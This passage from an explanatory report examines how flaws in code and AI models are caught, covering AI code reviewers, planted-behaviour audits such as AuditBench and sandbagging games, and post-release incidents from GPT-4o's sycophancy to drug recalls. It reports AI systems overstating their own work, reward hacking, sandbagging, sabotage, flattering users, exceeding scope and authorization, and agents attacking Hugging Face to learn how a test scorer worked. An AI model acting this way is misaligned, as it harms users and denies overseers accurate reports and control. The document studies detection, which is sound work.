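A warning isn't convincing just because its description is detailed and technically correct. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 265 cases in which a code change had introduced a security flaw. The reviewers often wrote nearly identical findings for the flawed change and for a version that fixed it, naming the same function and the same kind of vulnerability. If a critic is equally likely to give a warning whether or not the flaw is there, the warning alone is no evidence of a flaw. The judge has to test the claim against the code, which may be difficult. Leike mentions that proving a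 bug can take a complicated test case, and that the judge may then need another assistant to look for bugs in the test.

*PROBE* (2026) compared the bugs that AI agents reported when searching a whole project with those that the software's maintainers fixed. Agents simply asked to audit the code recovered under 1% of the fixed bugs. With a purpose-built set-up, the best of ten models recovered 20.8%, and at most 8.1% of any model's findings matched a fixed bug. Stronger models recovered more of the fixed bugs mainly because they reported more findings. Many of the unmatched findings were real bugs rather than false alarms, but the maintainers would have had to read through them to reach the ones they cared about.

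The opposite failure is a critic that fails to report problems. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3% of the untrue claims it examined, all made by agents about their own work, overstated how well the task had gone. The agents may behave differently when they review somebody else's work, but the finding is a good reason not to rely on the generator's own account of what could go wrong.

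### When generator and critic miss the same things

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that AI agents should replace most human code review. He thinks people who review large amounts of AI-written code end up approving whatever looks correct. He concedes that an AI reviewer from the same model family as the generator may miss the flaws that the generator tends to introduce. To reduce missed defects, he proposes using several independent agents, perhaps based on different models, and requiring them to agree before anyone uses the code.

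How much extra critics help depends on how different their mistakes are. Suppose each critic misses 30% of harmful flaws. If their misses are independent, two critics together miss 9% and ten miss almost none. Now suppose every critic misses the same 20% of flaws, and each independently misses one in eight of the rest. Each critic still misses 30%, but two together miss about 21%, and ten still miss 20%. Extra critics also add false alarms. If three critics each independently reject 28% of harmless outputs, requiring all three to approve would reject 63% of harmless outputs.

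The results of Sajadi and colleagues show considerable overlap between the models' warnings, even though three different companies made the models. On the 150 rewritten questions, GPT-4 gave 25 warnings, Llama 3 gave 19 and Claude 3 gave 18. If the warnings had been independent, at least one model would have given a warning on about 54 questions. The reported overlaps imply that the actual number was 34. Some flaws may be more obvious than others, which could explain the overlap but wouldn't help a reviewer find the rest.

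Newer agents also seem to have similar habits. All the models in *PROBE* reported similar types of bug, and they mentioned small local errors, such as wrong arithmetic, more often than the maintainers' fixes would suggest. Adding a different model as a reviewer may therefore help less than a company expects, and it can't help with a hazard that none of the models have learned about.

Combining different kinds of checker may work better than adding models. In Blain and Noiseux's study, six static analysis tools together caught only two of the 90 flaws that the formal tool had proved, while the AI models flagged 70 of the 89 they reviewed. The models' figure may overstate their ability, since the test had no harmless code, but the static analysis tools clearly check for different flaws. People and agents also complemented each other in *PROBE*, where the maintainers fixed many bugs that none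 of the agents' reports would have led them to, and the agents found real bugs that the maintainers had not fixed.

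## Audits of AI models with planted behaviours

In some experiments, one team plants a flaw in an AI model instead of in a piece of code, and a second team has to find it without being told what it is. For example, the first team could train a model to add a line that logs password hashes whenever it writes payroll software, but to write ordinary code the rest of the time. The second team could ask this model for anything, from poems to legal advice, so to find the flaw they would have to ask for payroll software and then notice the logging line.

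An audit with a planted behaviour is closer to an open check than a benchmark is, because the auditors have to decide what to test. A benchmark is a fixed set of tests for properties its designers chose, so a good score is evidence about those properties only.

An audit also examines many of a model's outputs, whereas the payroll reviewer has just one, and the larger sample helps to find rare faults. If a model logged hashes in one of every 1,000 programs it wrote, a sample of 2,100 programs would have an 88% chance of containing at least one faulty program. But if it did so only in payroll software and no test involved payroll, more tests of the same kind would not reveal the fault. Even a good audit of the model does not show whether a particular function is faulty.

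### A hidden objective

The best-known study of this kind is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025). Its model had a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means getting high training scores in ways the developers did not intend. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) reports that three of the four human teams who investigated the model found this objective. That is encouraging, but with only four teams, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to nearly 100%.

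People can't play the game again once they know the answer, so researchers have since given it to AI agents. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity. The agent found the model's hidden goal in only 13% of runs, partly because it tended to fixate on its early ideas. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Searching the training data and examining the internal activity were key to finding the goal, and a reviewer who has only the payroll function can't do either. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so the result may not carry over to other models.

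Anthropic built a second agent that wrote tests for a behaviour from a description of it. The tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. A third agent looked for anything concerning and found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read many suspicious transcripts to identify the behaviours. The agents had different tasks, so these figures don't measure how much a description helps.

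### Fifty-six models

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test, also called AuditBench. For each of 14 behaviours, they trained four models to show it. Some of the models withhold information from users who might harm animals. Others invent citations about AI safety, subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, or give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. At the end of each run it could make ten guesses, and another AI model judged whether any of them captured the planted behaviour. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool. This tool had a separate AI model write up to 100 varied pieces of text, which the audited model continued outside the usual chat format. When the agent had to write these texts itself,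 it did no better than with chat alone, partly because it did not use the tool at all in two-thirds of the runs.

Repeating an audit helps much less than you would expect from the average success rate of 35.5%, because each run tends to miss the same behaviours. If every run independently had that chance of success, 16 runs would find the behaviour 99.9% of the time. In practice, success varied widely. With ordinary chat, the agent found the animal-welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 runs, but it succeeded in only 1 of 16 with a model that expressed scepticism about AI regulation when a conversation turned to specific laws. Several tools raised that to 14 or 15. On the hardest quarter of the models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

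The agent sometimes failed to identify the planted behaviour even when it had the evidence. One model's planted behaviour was to write programs that contained the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. A tool for examining the model's internal activity pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and didn't identify the behaviour. In another case, the agent had summaries describing a model that grew steadily more enthusiastic during conversations, but mistook this for a tendency to agree with users.

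Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to check whether evidence supports a hypothesis but hard to find the right hypothesis among so many. This directly supports the distinction between specified and open checks. In the earlier notation, the agent often had much of w but had not been given h.

### What Petri's scenarios found and missed

AuditBench's tools included Petri, an automated tester that works from written starting scenarios. One AI model plays the people in the scenario and simulates any tools, and another scores the resulting conversation (Anthropic, *Petri*, 2025). In one scenario, the tester poses as a hospital administrator and checks whether the AI model being tested disables a monitoring system before recommending expensive treatments.

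Sheshadri and colleagues ran Petri on every model with the same 106 scenarios, three times each. They then gave their investigating agent the 50 conversations per model that seemed most concerning or bizarre. The agent could still chat with the model as before, but its success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. The results for two of the behaviours moved in opposite directions:

| Planted behaviour | Found with chat alone | Found with chat and Petri's conversations |
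|---|---|---|
| Deferring to users even when they are wrong | 17 of 64 runs (27%) | 41 of 64 runs (64%) |
| Withholding information from users who might harm animals | 60 of 64 runs (94%) | 37 of 64 runs (58%) |

Most of the scenarios gave the model an opportunity for sabotage, and Sheshadri and colleagues note that this doesn't closely match the planted behaviours. Petri's advantage with deference may be due as much to the length of its conversations, which ran for up to 15 turns. A model that gives in to a persistent user may not do so in its first reply.

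The fall for animal welfare is more surprising, because the agent could have found that behaviour in its usual way. But agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of them used their questions to follow up ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which the other agents almost never raised. So the list of scenarios left out animal welfare and also drew the agent away from its own search. The surgeons who missed a stray screw while following outlines on a screen may have had a similar problem.

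A longer list of scenarios would probably help. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70, and Anthropic has since handed the tool's development to a non-profit. The default set in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* now has more than 170. But people still have to supply most of the ideas. Anthropic said in 2025 that models were good at writing variations on a scenario but not particularly strong at inventing new strategies. As with a hazard list, the number of scenarios is a poor measure of coverage.

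Petri's results can also change a lot when researchers name the behaviour but vary the other material they give the tester. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to look for three behaviours in coding agents, including unintended workarounds on impossible tasks. Scores for this behaviour ran from 1 to 10. Giving the tester records of the agent's performance on a related benchmark raised the average score in all four pairings of tester and agent, from 1.7 to 6.1 in one of them. Other researchers had found that a real codebase made scenarios more realistic, but giving the tester one lowered the average score in two pairings, from 4.8 to 1.3 in one of them.

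Most of the increase remained when the tester received only the benchmark's abstract, without any records. A short description of how cheating could arise may have been more useful than many examples. The increase disappeared when Slater and colleagues framed the behaviour differently, and neither resource had a consistent effect on the other two behaviours. Each result comes from about 20 conversations, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain. Even so, someone who saw only an average of 1.3 could easily conclude that the agent rarely cheats.

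### Audits before release

AI companies use similar methods on real models. Anthropic's third agent helped to audit Claude Opus 4 before its release in 2025 and found behaviours that nobody had planted, including a "spiritual bliss" state in which conversations drift towards spiritual themes. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, used an early version of Petri to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

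In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether an audit of this kind would catch a dangerous model. They ran a lighter version of Anthropic's audit on five models, three of which sabotaged the company's work, for example by deleting data. About 700 scenarios produced some 2,100 conversations. Bowman, who has a similar role in the real audits, had two hours to study the results and classified all five models correctly. He was more than 97% confident in his classification of each saboteur.

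Petri's overall reports and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. The conversations contained clear sabotage by the other two, and the summaries of individual conversations usually mentioned it, but the tool lost this evidence when it combined thousands of summaries. Bowman found it by reading the conversations with the highest scores. Treutlein and colleagues think the tool would have succeeded on its own if the two harmless models had behaved as well as the ones Anthropic releases.

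This was a specified check because Bowman knew he was looking for sabotage. The saboteurs also did not try to avoid detection, and some of their sabotage affected work unrelated to Anthropic, which made it easier to find.

Auditors did much worse when another team was trying to fool them, even though they knew what to look for. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked auditors to decide which of five models were sandbagging, or concealing what they could do. Three were harmless. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one model correctly and flagged all three harmless ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they got two right, fewer than the 2.5 expected on average from tossing a coin for each model. One team and five models are too few to estimate a detection rate reliably.

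*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that doesn't require the auditor to find the situation that triggers a hidden behaviour, though the auditor must already suspect the behaviour. The test briefly trains a model on examples of the behaviour while changing only a small share of its parameters (the numbers that determine its responses). A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form tends to learn it faster than one that doesn't.

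The method can work even when the suspicion is somewhat inaccurate. For the AuditBench model that is sceptical of AI regulation, Kane and colleagues used examples of an assistant dismissing safety checks and urging the rapid release of AI models. These examples were close enough to the model's actual behaviour to distinguish it from an ordinary model. The method also worked on the six other AuditBench models they tried, but they have not yet compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

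### Why the success rates may be too high or too low

AuditBench's success rates of 35.5% and 58.0% are probably too high as estimates for an open check. The agent knew that every model had a planted behaviour, so it had no reason to approve a model after a few ordinary conversations. It also had ten guesses. An agent that always included flettery, self-promotion and emotional attachment among them would be right for three of the 14 behaviours, or 21% of the time, without looking at the models.

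In a real audit, somebody would have to investigate all ten guesses. If each successful run with ordinary chat contained one correct guess, only about 3.6% of all guesses were right. The success rates also don't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a harmless model, since every model it audited had a planted behaviour.

As with other planted flaws, somebody had to think of each of the 14 behaviours before it could be planted, so none is a harm that people have no concept of. Sheshadri and colleagues add that such narrow training may leave traces that make a behaviour easier to find than one that emerges more diffusely.

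The rates may also be too low. Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and each investigation ended once it had written 25,000 tokens, or roughly 19,000 words. A stronger agent with a higher limit would probably do better. The agent may also have found faults that the models already had before the behaviours were planted, and these would have counted as wrong guesses. The models rarely disclose their planted behaviour when asked, whereas a model with an accidental fault might describe it freely.

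Some planted behaviours may also be too faint to test fairly. Sheshadri and colleagues found that all 56 models showed their planted behaviour more than an untrained model did. But when Kane and colleagues chose models from a second set, built on a smaller model, they first screened out those that did not show their behaviour clearly enough.

Better agents and clearer behaviours would remove most of the reasons to think the rates are too low. But a higher score on AuditBench would still be weak evidence about hazards nobody has imagined, because the planted behaviours would be no more like those hazards than before.

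Behaviours that nobody planted are better evidence on this point. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that anyone can download, sometimes claims to have run code when it has no way to run it. Kane and colleagues did not see this with their own test prompts, and other researchers had needed a large automated search to find prompts that trigger it. The search shows that auditors can find a fault that nobody planted, but without a known answer to check against, nobody can calculate what share of the model's faults the search missed.

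## Harms found only after release

A released product reaches more people, in more situations, than any audit can simulate. It sometimes harms users in ways that no experimenter planted, and occasionally somebody works out why. Usually nobody had tested for the harm, a test had missed it, or someone had noticed a problem and been overruled. Nobody had tested the sedative thalidomide for the harm it caused, and tests of an early rotavirus vaccine missed the harm it caused. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT in April 2025, it had no release test for the update's fault, and it set aside the doubts of testers who had sensed that something was wrong.

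### A flattering update to ChatGPT

An update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, made it more sycophantic, so it tried too hard to please people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

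OpenAI had tested the update on sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Its safety tests dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, but also included high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide. Experienced staff talked to the model in what the company calls "vibe checks". In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which answers they preferred and how they used the model.

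None of OpenAI's release tests tracked sycophancy, even though the company already knew about the risk. Its published guidelines for its models explicitly discouraged sycophancy, staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

OpenAI's update mostly did well on the test questions, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on these impressions. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

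The A/B test was a particularly poor check for sycophancy because, like part of the training, it relied on user preferences. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably made things worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes how a sycophantic model may exploit quirks in its evaluators instead of giving better answers. If training and testing both rely on the same quirk, the fault itself may produce a good test result.

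The update also combined changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the problem when combined. A reviewer who checks each change separately can miss this kind of harm, as with the two payroll files that reveal everyone's salary only to someone who has both.

The testers' doubts are harder to weigh. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers feel that something is off with 60% of the faulty updates and 20% of the good ones. Their doubts would then raise the chance of a fault from 10% to 25%, which would justify a closer look but not necessarily cancelling the update. OpenAI didn't report in either of its accounts how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so outsiders can't work out the real figure. A short delay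 would probably have done little harm, and OpenAI might have learned what was bothering the testers by questioning them further.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The company then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an optional early testing phase for some releases. It also said that problems in areas such as deception, reliability and personality could now block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. The sycophancy tests should help catch another sycophantic model. The promise to act on testers' impressions could matter more for faults that nobody has thought to test for, provided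 the company keeps it when users like the product.

Besides better tests, the reviewers needed to know how people were using the model, because flattery does more damage to someone deciding whether to leave a marriage than to someone who wants help with a spreadsheet. OpenAI says that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a main focus of its safety work.

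### A model that failed tests of its scope

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled a release because of specific problems it had identified in the model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in an interview that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. It went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and at times turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. It also wasn't always honest about what it had and hadn't done.

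As with GPT-4o, there were good reasons to launch GPT-6.1 Astra. It was better than earlier models at completing difficult tasks without human help, and Jain said it was less "lazy". But this time the concerns were specific. LBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of latest model amid safety concerns* quotes a statement in which she referred to "staying within scope and authorization" and to how the model tells users about its work. Testers who can show that a model exceeds its authority more often than its predecessor have a much stronger case than testers who say that it feels off.

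Two cases can't show how much difference the named tests made. OpenAI had other reasons to be cautious: it had promised in 2025 to let behavioural problems block launches, and it had spent the summer of 2026 investigating agents that broke into other organisations' systems. Jain's interview gives no test scores, so readers can't tell how far the model fell short. Because the public never used the model, nobody will find out what harm, if any, the decision prevented.

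Someone also has to decide how much of an identified fault is acceptable. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and keeping it from giving up as soon as a task gets difficult. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding, from its safety report on two later models, that both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI released them anyway. The lapse may have been milder than the one in GPT-6.1 Astra, but the company evidently does not treat every decline in honest reporting as reason to stop a launch. By contrast, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that this cheaper model is more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within scope and to disclose its limitations.

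OpenAI will use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. It plans to look for the cause of the problems and to reward the right behaviour in training. This training could remove the fault, or it could teach a model to behave well mainly in situations that resemble the tests. A note added to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings, and says readers should consider the results alongside evidence that the model can recognise an evaluation.

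### Whether anyone foresaw the Hugging Face attack

A model can also do harm before anyone decides whether to release it, and a review immediately before release comes too late to prevent that harm. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on them. According to Fortune (2026), the attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and another model that OpenAI had not released. Mint reports that many of the publicly known incidents with OpenAI's agents involved internal models that the company never meant to release.

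OpenAI had foreseen the hazard in general terms. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which sets out how it handles severe risks, defines a "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability. According to Help Net Security, a model can reach this level by planning and carrying out a new attack on a well-defended target when given only a high-level goal. The framework requires safeguards while such a model is being developed, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. But OpenAI did not place any model at this level until September 2026, so this requirement apparently did not yet apply to the models in the July test.

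METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack and reported in August 2026 that it seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scorer worked, not at stealing the answers. Researchers already knew that AI systems try to get high scores in unintended ways, and had trained a model to do so for an audit. Automated hacking and gaming a test were both familiar hazards, so the attack looks more like a known hazard with inadequate safeguards than an unknown unknown. This does not prove that anyone had prepared for agents attacking an outside company to understand a test.

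After the attack, OpenAI built an evaluation that gives a model an impossible or corrupted task and records whether it exceeds its scope instead of stopping to ask for help. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in the released product, exceeded its scope in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI designed and ran the test itself. It is unclear whether this was one of the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra later failed.

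### New drugs after approval

Medicines provide a better record of how often serious problems appear after release than a few well-known incidents, which can't show frequency. This is because companies test medicines for stated outcomes before approval and regulators monitor them for years afterwards.

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) followed 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median of 11.7 years, 71 of them (32%) had at least one safety event. The 123 events were three withdrawals, 61 new boxed warnings (the most serious kind on a US drug label) and 59 FDA safety announcements. Half of the affected drugs had their first event more than 4.2 years after approval.

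The share of drugs with harms found only after release depends a lot on what researchers count. A 2002 study by Lasser and colleagues counted only withdrawals and new boxed warnings. Of the 548 drugs approved from 1975 to 1999, 56 (10%) had one or the other, though the study followed many of the newer drugs for only a few years.

Neither figure is the share of drugs with a harm that nobody had listed, because a new warning can concern a known side effect that turned out to be more serious or more common than expected. A warning also doesn't mean that approval was a mistake, since most of these drugs stayed on the market and many patients presumably still benefited. The drugs without an event may also have harms that nobody has noticed. Still, about a third of these drugs needed a significant new warning or worse, even after years of tests by companies with a strong financial reason to avoid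 surprises.

Trials miss some harms partly because they include far fewer people than later take the drug. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 5,000, a trial that gives it to 1,000 people has only an 18% chance of including at least one case. Once a million people take the drug, about 200 will be harmed.

The rotavirus vaccine RotaShield shows that trials can fail to establish a harm even when the hazard has been identified. Its trials recorded five cases of intussusception, a dangerous condition in which part of the bowel folds into itself, among 10,054 vaccinated infants and one among 4,633 others. The difference could easily have been due to chance. The vaccine went on sale in the United States in 1998. By July 1999, a national reporting system had received 15 reports of the condition in vaccinated infants, and health officials recommended suspending the vaccine's use. The manufacturer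 withdrew it that October.

Later estimates put the risk at around one extra case of intussusception per 10,000 vaccinated infants, so researchers could have expected only about one in the trials. In the hazard-list formula, intussusception was on the list, but its detection rate was far too low. Researchers tested the next two rotavirus vaccines on more than 60,000 infants each.

### Thalidomide and a missing test

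The routine tests of thalidomide did not check for birth defects. Regulators did not then routinely require companies to test drugs on pregnant animals. The drug went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. More than 10,000 children were born with severe defects, often with very short or missing limbs. In 1961 the doctors Widukind Lenz, in Germany, and William McBride, in Australia, separately linked the defects to the drug, and the manufacturer withdrew it in West Germany that November.

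In 1966 the FDA issued guidelines for testing drugs' effects on reproduction, which included tests on pregnant animals of more than one species. Using several species matters because thalidomide causes few birth defects in rats and mice but does cause them in rabbits. If companies had added "harm to unborn children" to their list of harms and tested only pregnant rats, they might well have approved the drug anyway.

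Thalidomide never went on general sale in the United States, although the manufacturer's American partner had given it to doctors for trials. Frances Kelsey, the FDA officer who reviewed it, thought the evidence of safety was inadequate. She was concerned about reports of nerve damage in adults, and also asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. Her concern about a known harm helped keep the drug off the market until doctors discovered a much worse one. A reviewer can therefore sometimes stop an unlisted harm by insisting on good evidence about a listed one, but only if the product has both.

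### How reporting systems detect unlisted effects

Lenz and McBride could recognise the pattern partly because the limb defects were normally rare. The harm is much harder to detect when a drug makes a common illness slightly more common. Suppose two of a doctor's 200 older patients would have a heart attack in an average year, and a drug that all 200 take raises this to three. The doctor would have no reason to suspect the drug.

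After thalidomide, several countries set up systems to combine reports from many doctors. The United Kingdom's Yellow Card scheme, for example, began in 1964. A doctor can report any suspected side effect, whether or not it is on the drug's label. Analysts then look for effects that turn up unusually often with one drug. A common measure is the *proportional reporting ratio*:

ratio = (share of this drug's reports that mention the effect) / (share of all other drugs' reports that mention it)

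Suppose a database has 500 reports about a new drug, and 20 of them (4%) mention liver failure. Of a million reports about other drugs, 5,000 (0.5%) mention it. The ratio of the two percentages is 8, which would normally lead somebody to investigate. Nobody had to suspect liver failure in advance, since a computer can calculate this ratio for every drug and every effect.

This turns an open check into a very large number of specified ones. With 2,000 drugs and 10,000 effects there are 20 million pairs, so even if only one harmless pair in 10,000 crossed the threshold by chance, investigators would have about 2,000 false alarms. They can reduce these by requiring several reports of each effect and by reading the cases. The ratio also doesn't measure risk, because the database doesn't record how many people took the drug without trouble, and news coverage of a side effect can prompt more people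 to report it.

Someone still has to suspect the drug and send a report. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that, in the median study, 94% of side effects went unreported. The side effect also needs a category in the database, because reports of an effect that medicine has no name for may end up under several headings and never form a pattern.

AI has nothing as well developed. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, monitors AI incidents and hazards through news coverage. Its record includes more than accidents. For example, its entry *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025) concerns a model that could plausibly lead to harm but had not yet done so. But the monitor will mostly miss harms that no journalist has heard about, and news stories rarely show how many people used a system safely.

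Users and staff noticed the GPT-4o fault within days because excessive flattery is obvious in a single conversation. If the update had instead made people slightly lonelier over a year, each user would have struggled to separate its effect from everything else in their life.

### When learning from incidents fails

Thalidomide, RotaShield and GPT-4o led to better tests, but nobody can count the harms that are still unnoticed. A release, unlike an audit with planted behaviours, has no known list of problems to check findings against, and Good–Turing estimates leave out unrecorded harms. A long period without new reports could mean that a product is safe or that people are not linking harms to it.

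Hindsight also makes a missed fault look more obvious than it was. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in real cases where a patient had been injured. For some of them, the researchers changed only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The share who rated the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was described as permanent.

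Hindsight can make a tester's remark that GPT-4o felt slightly off look like a clear warning. It can also distort judgments about whether OpenAI foresaw the attack on Hugging Face, because a framework that names broad risks will seem to have predicted almost any later incident, including many that nobody imagined when writing it. A fairer test would be whether the framework led anyone to prepare for that kind of incident before it happened. One way to reduce hindsight bias is to record reviewers' doubts before each release and later count how many mattered.

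The most serious limit concerns harms that nobody can reverse. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in about a day because the model ran on the company's own computers. It can't do that with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of such a model for more safety tests. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (The Hans India, *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*).

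Withdrawing thalidomide protected later children but could not undo the injuries the drug had already caused. If the first incident were an epidemic or a lasting loss of control over important systems, people might not have a comparable chance to improve the tests afterwards. A company can reduce the risk by releasing a product to a few thousand people first, but this helps only if the harm stays within that group and appears before the wider release.
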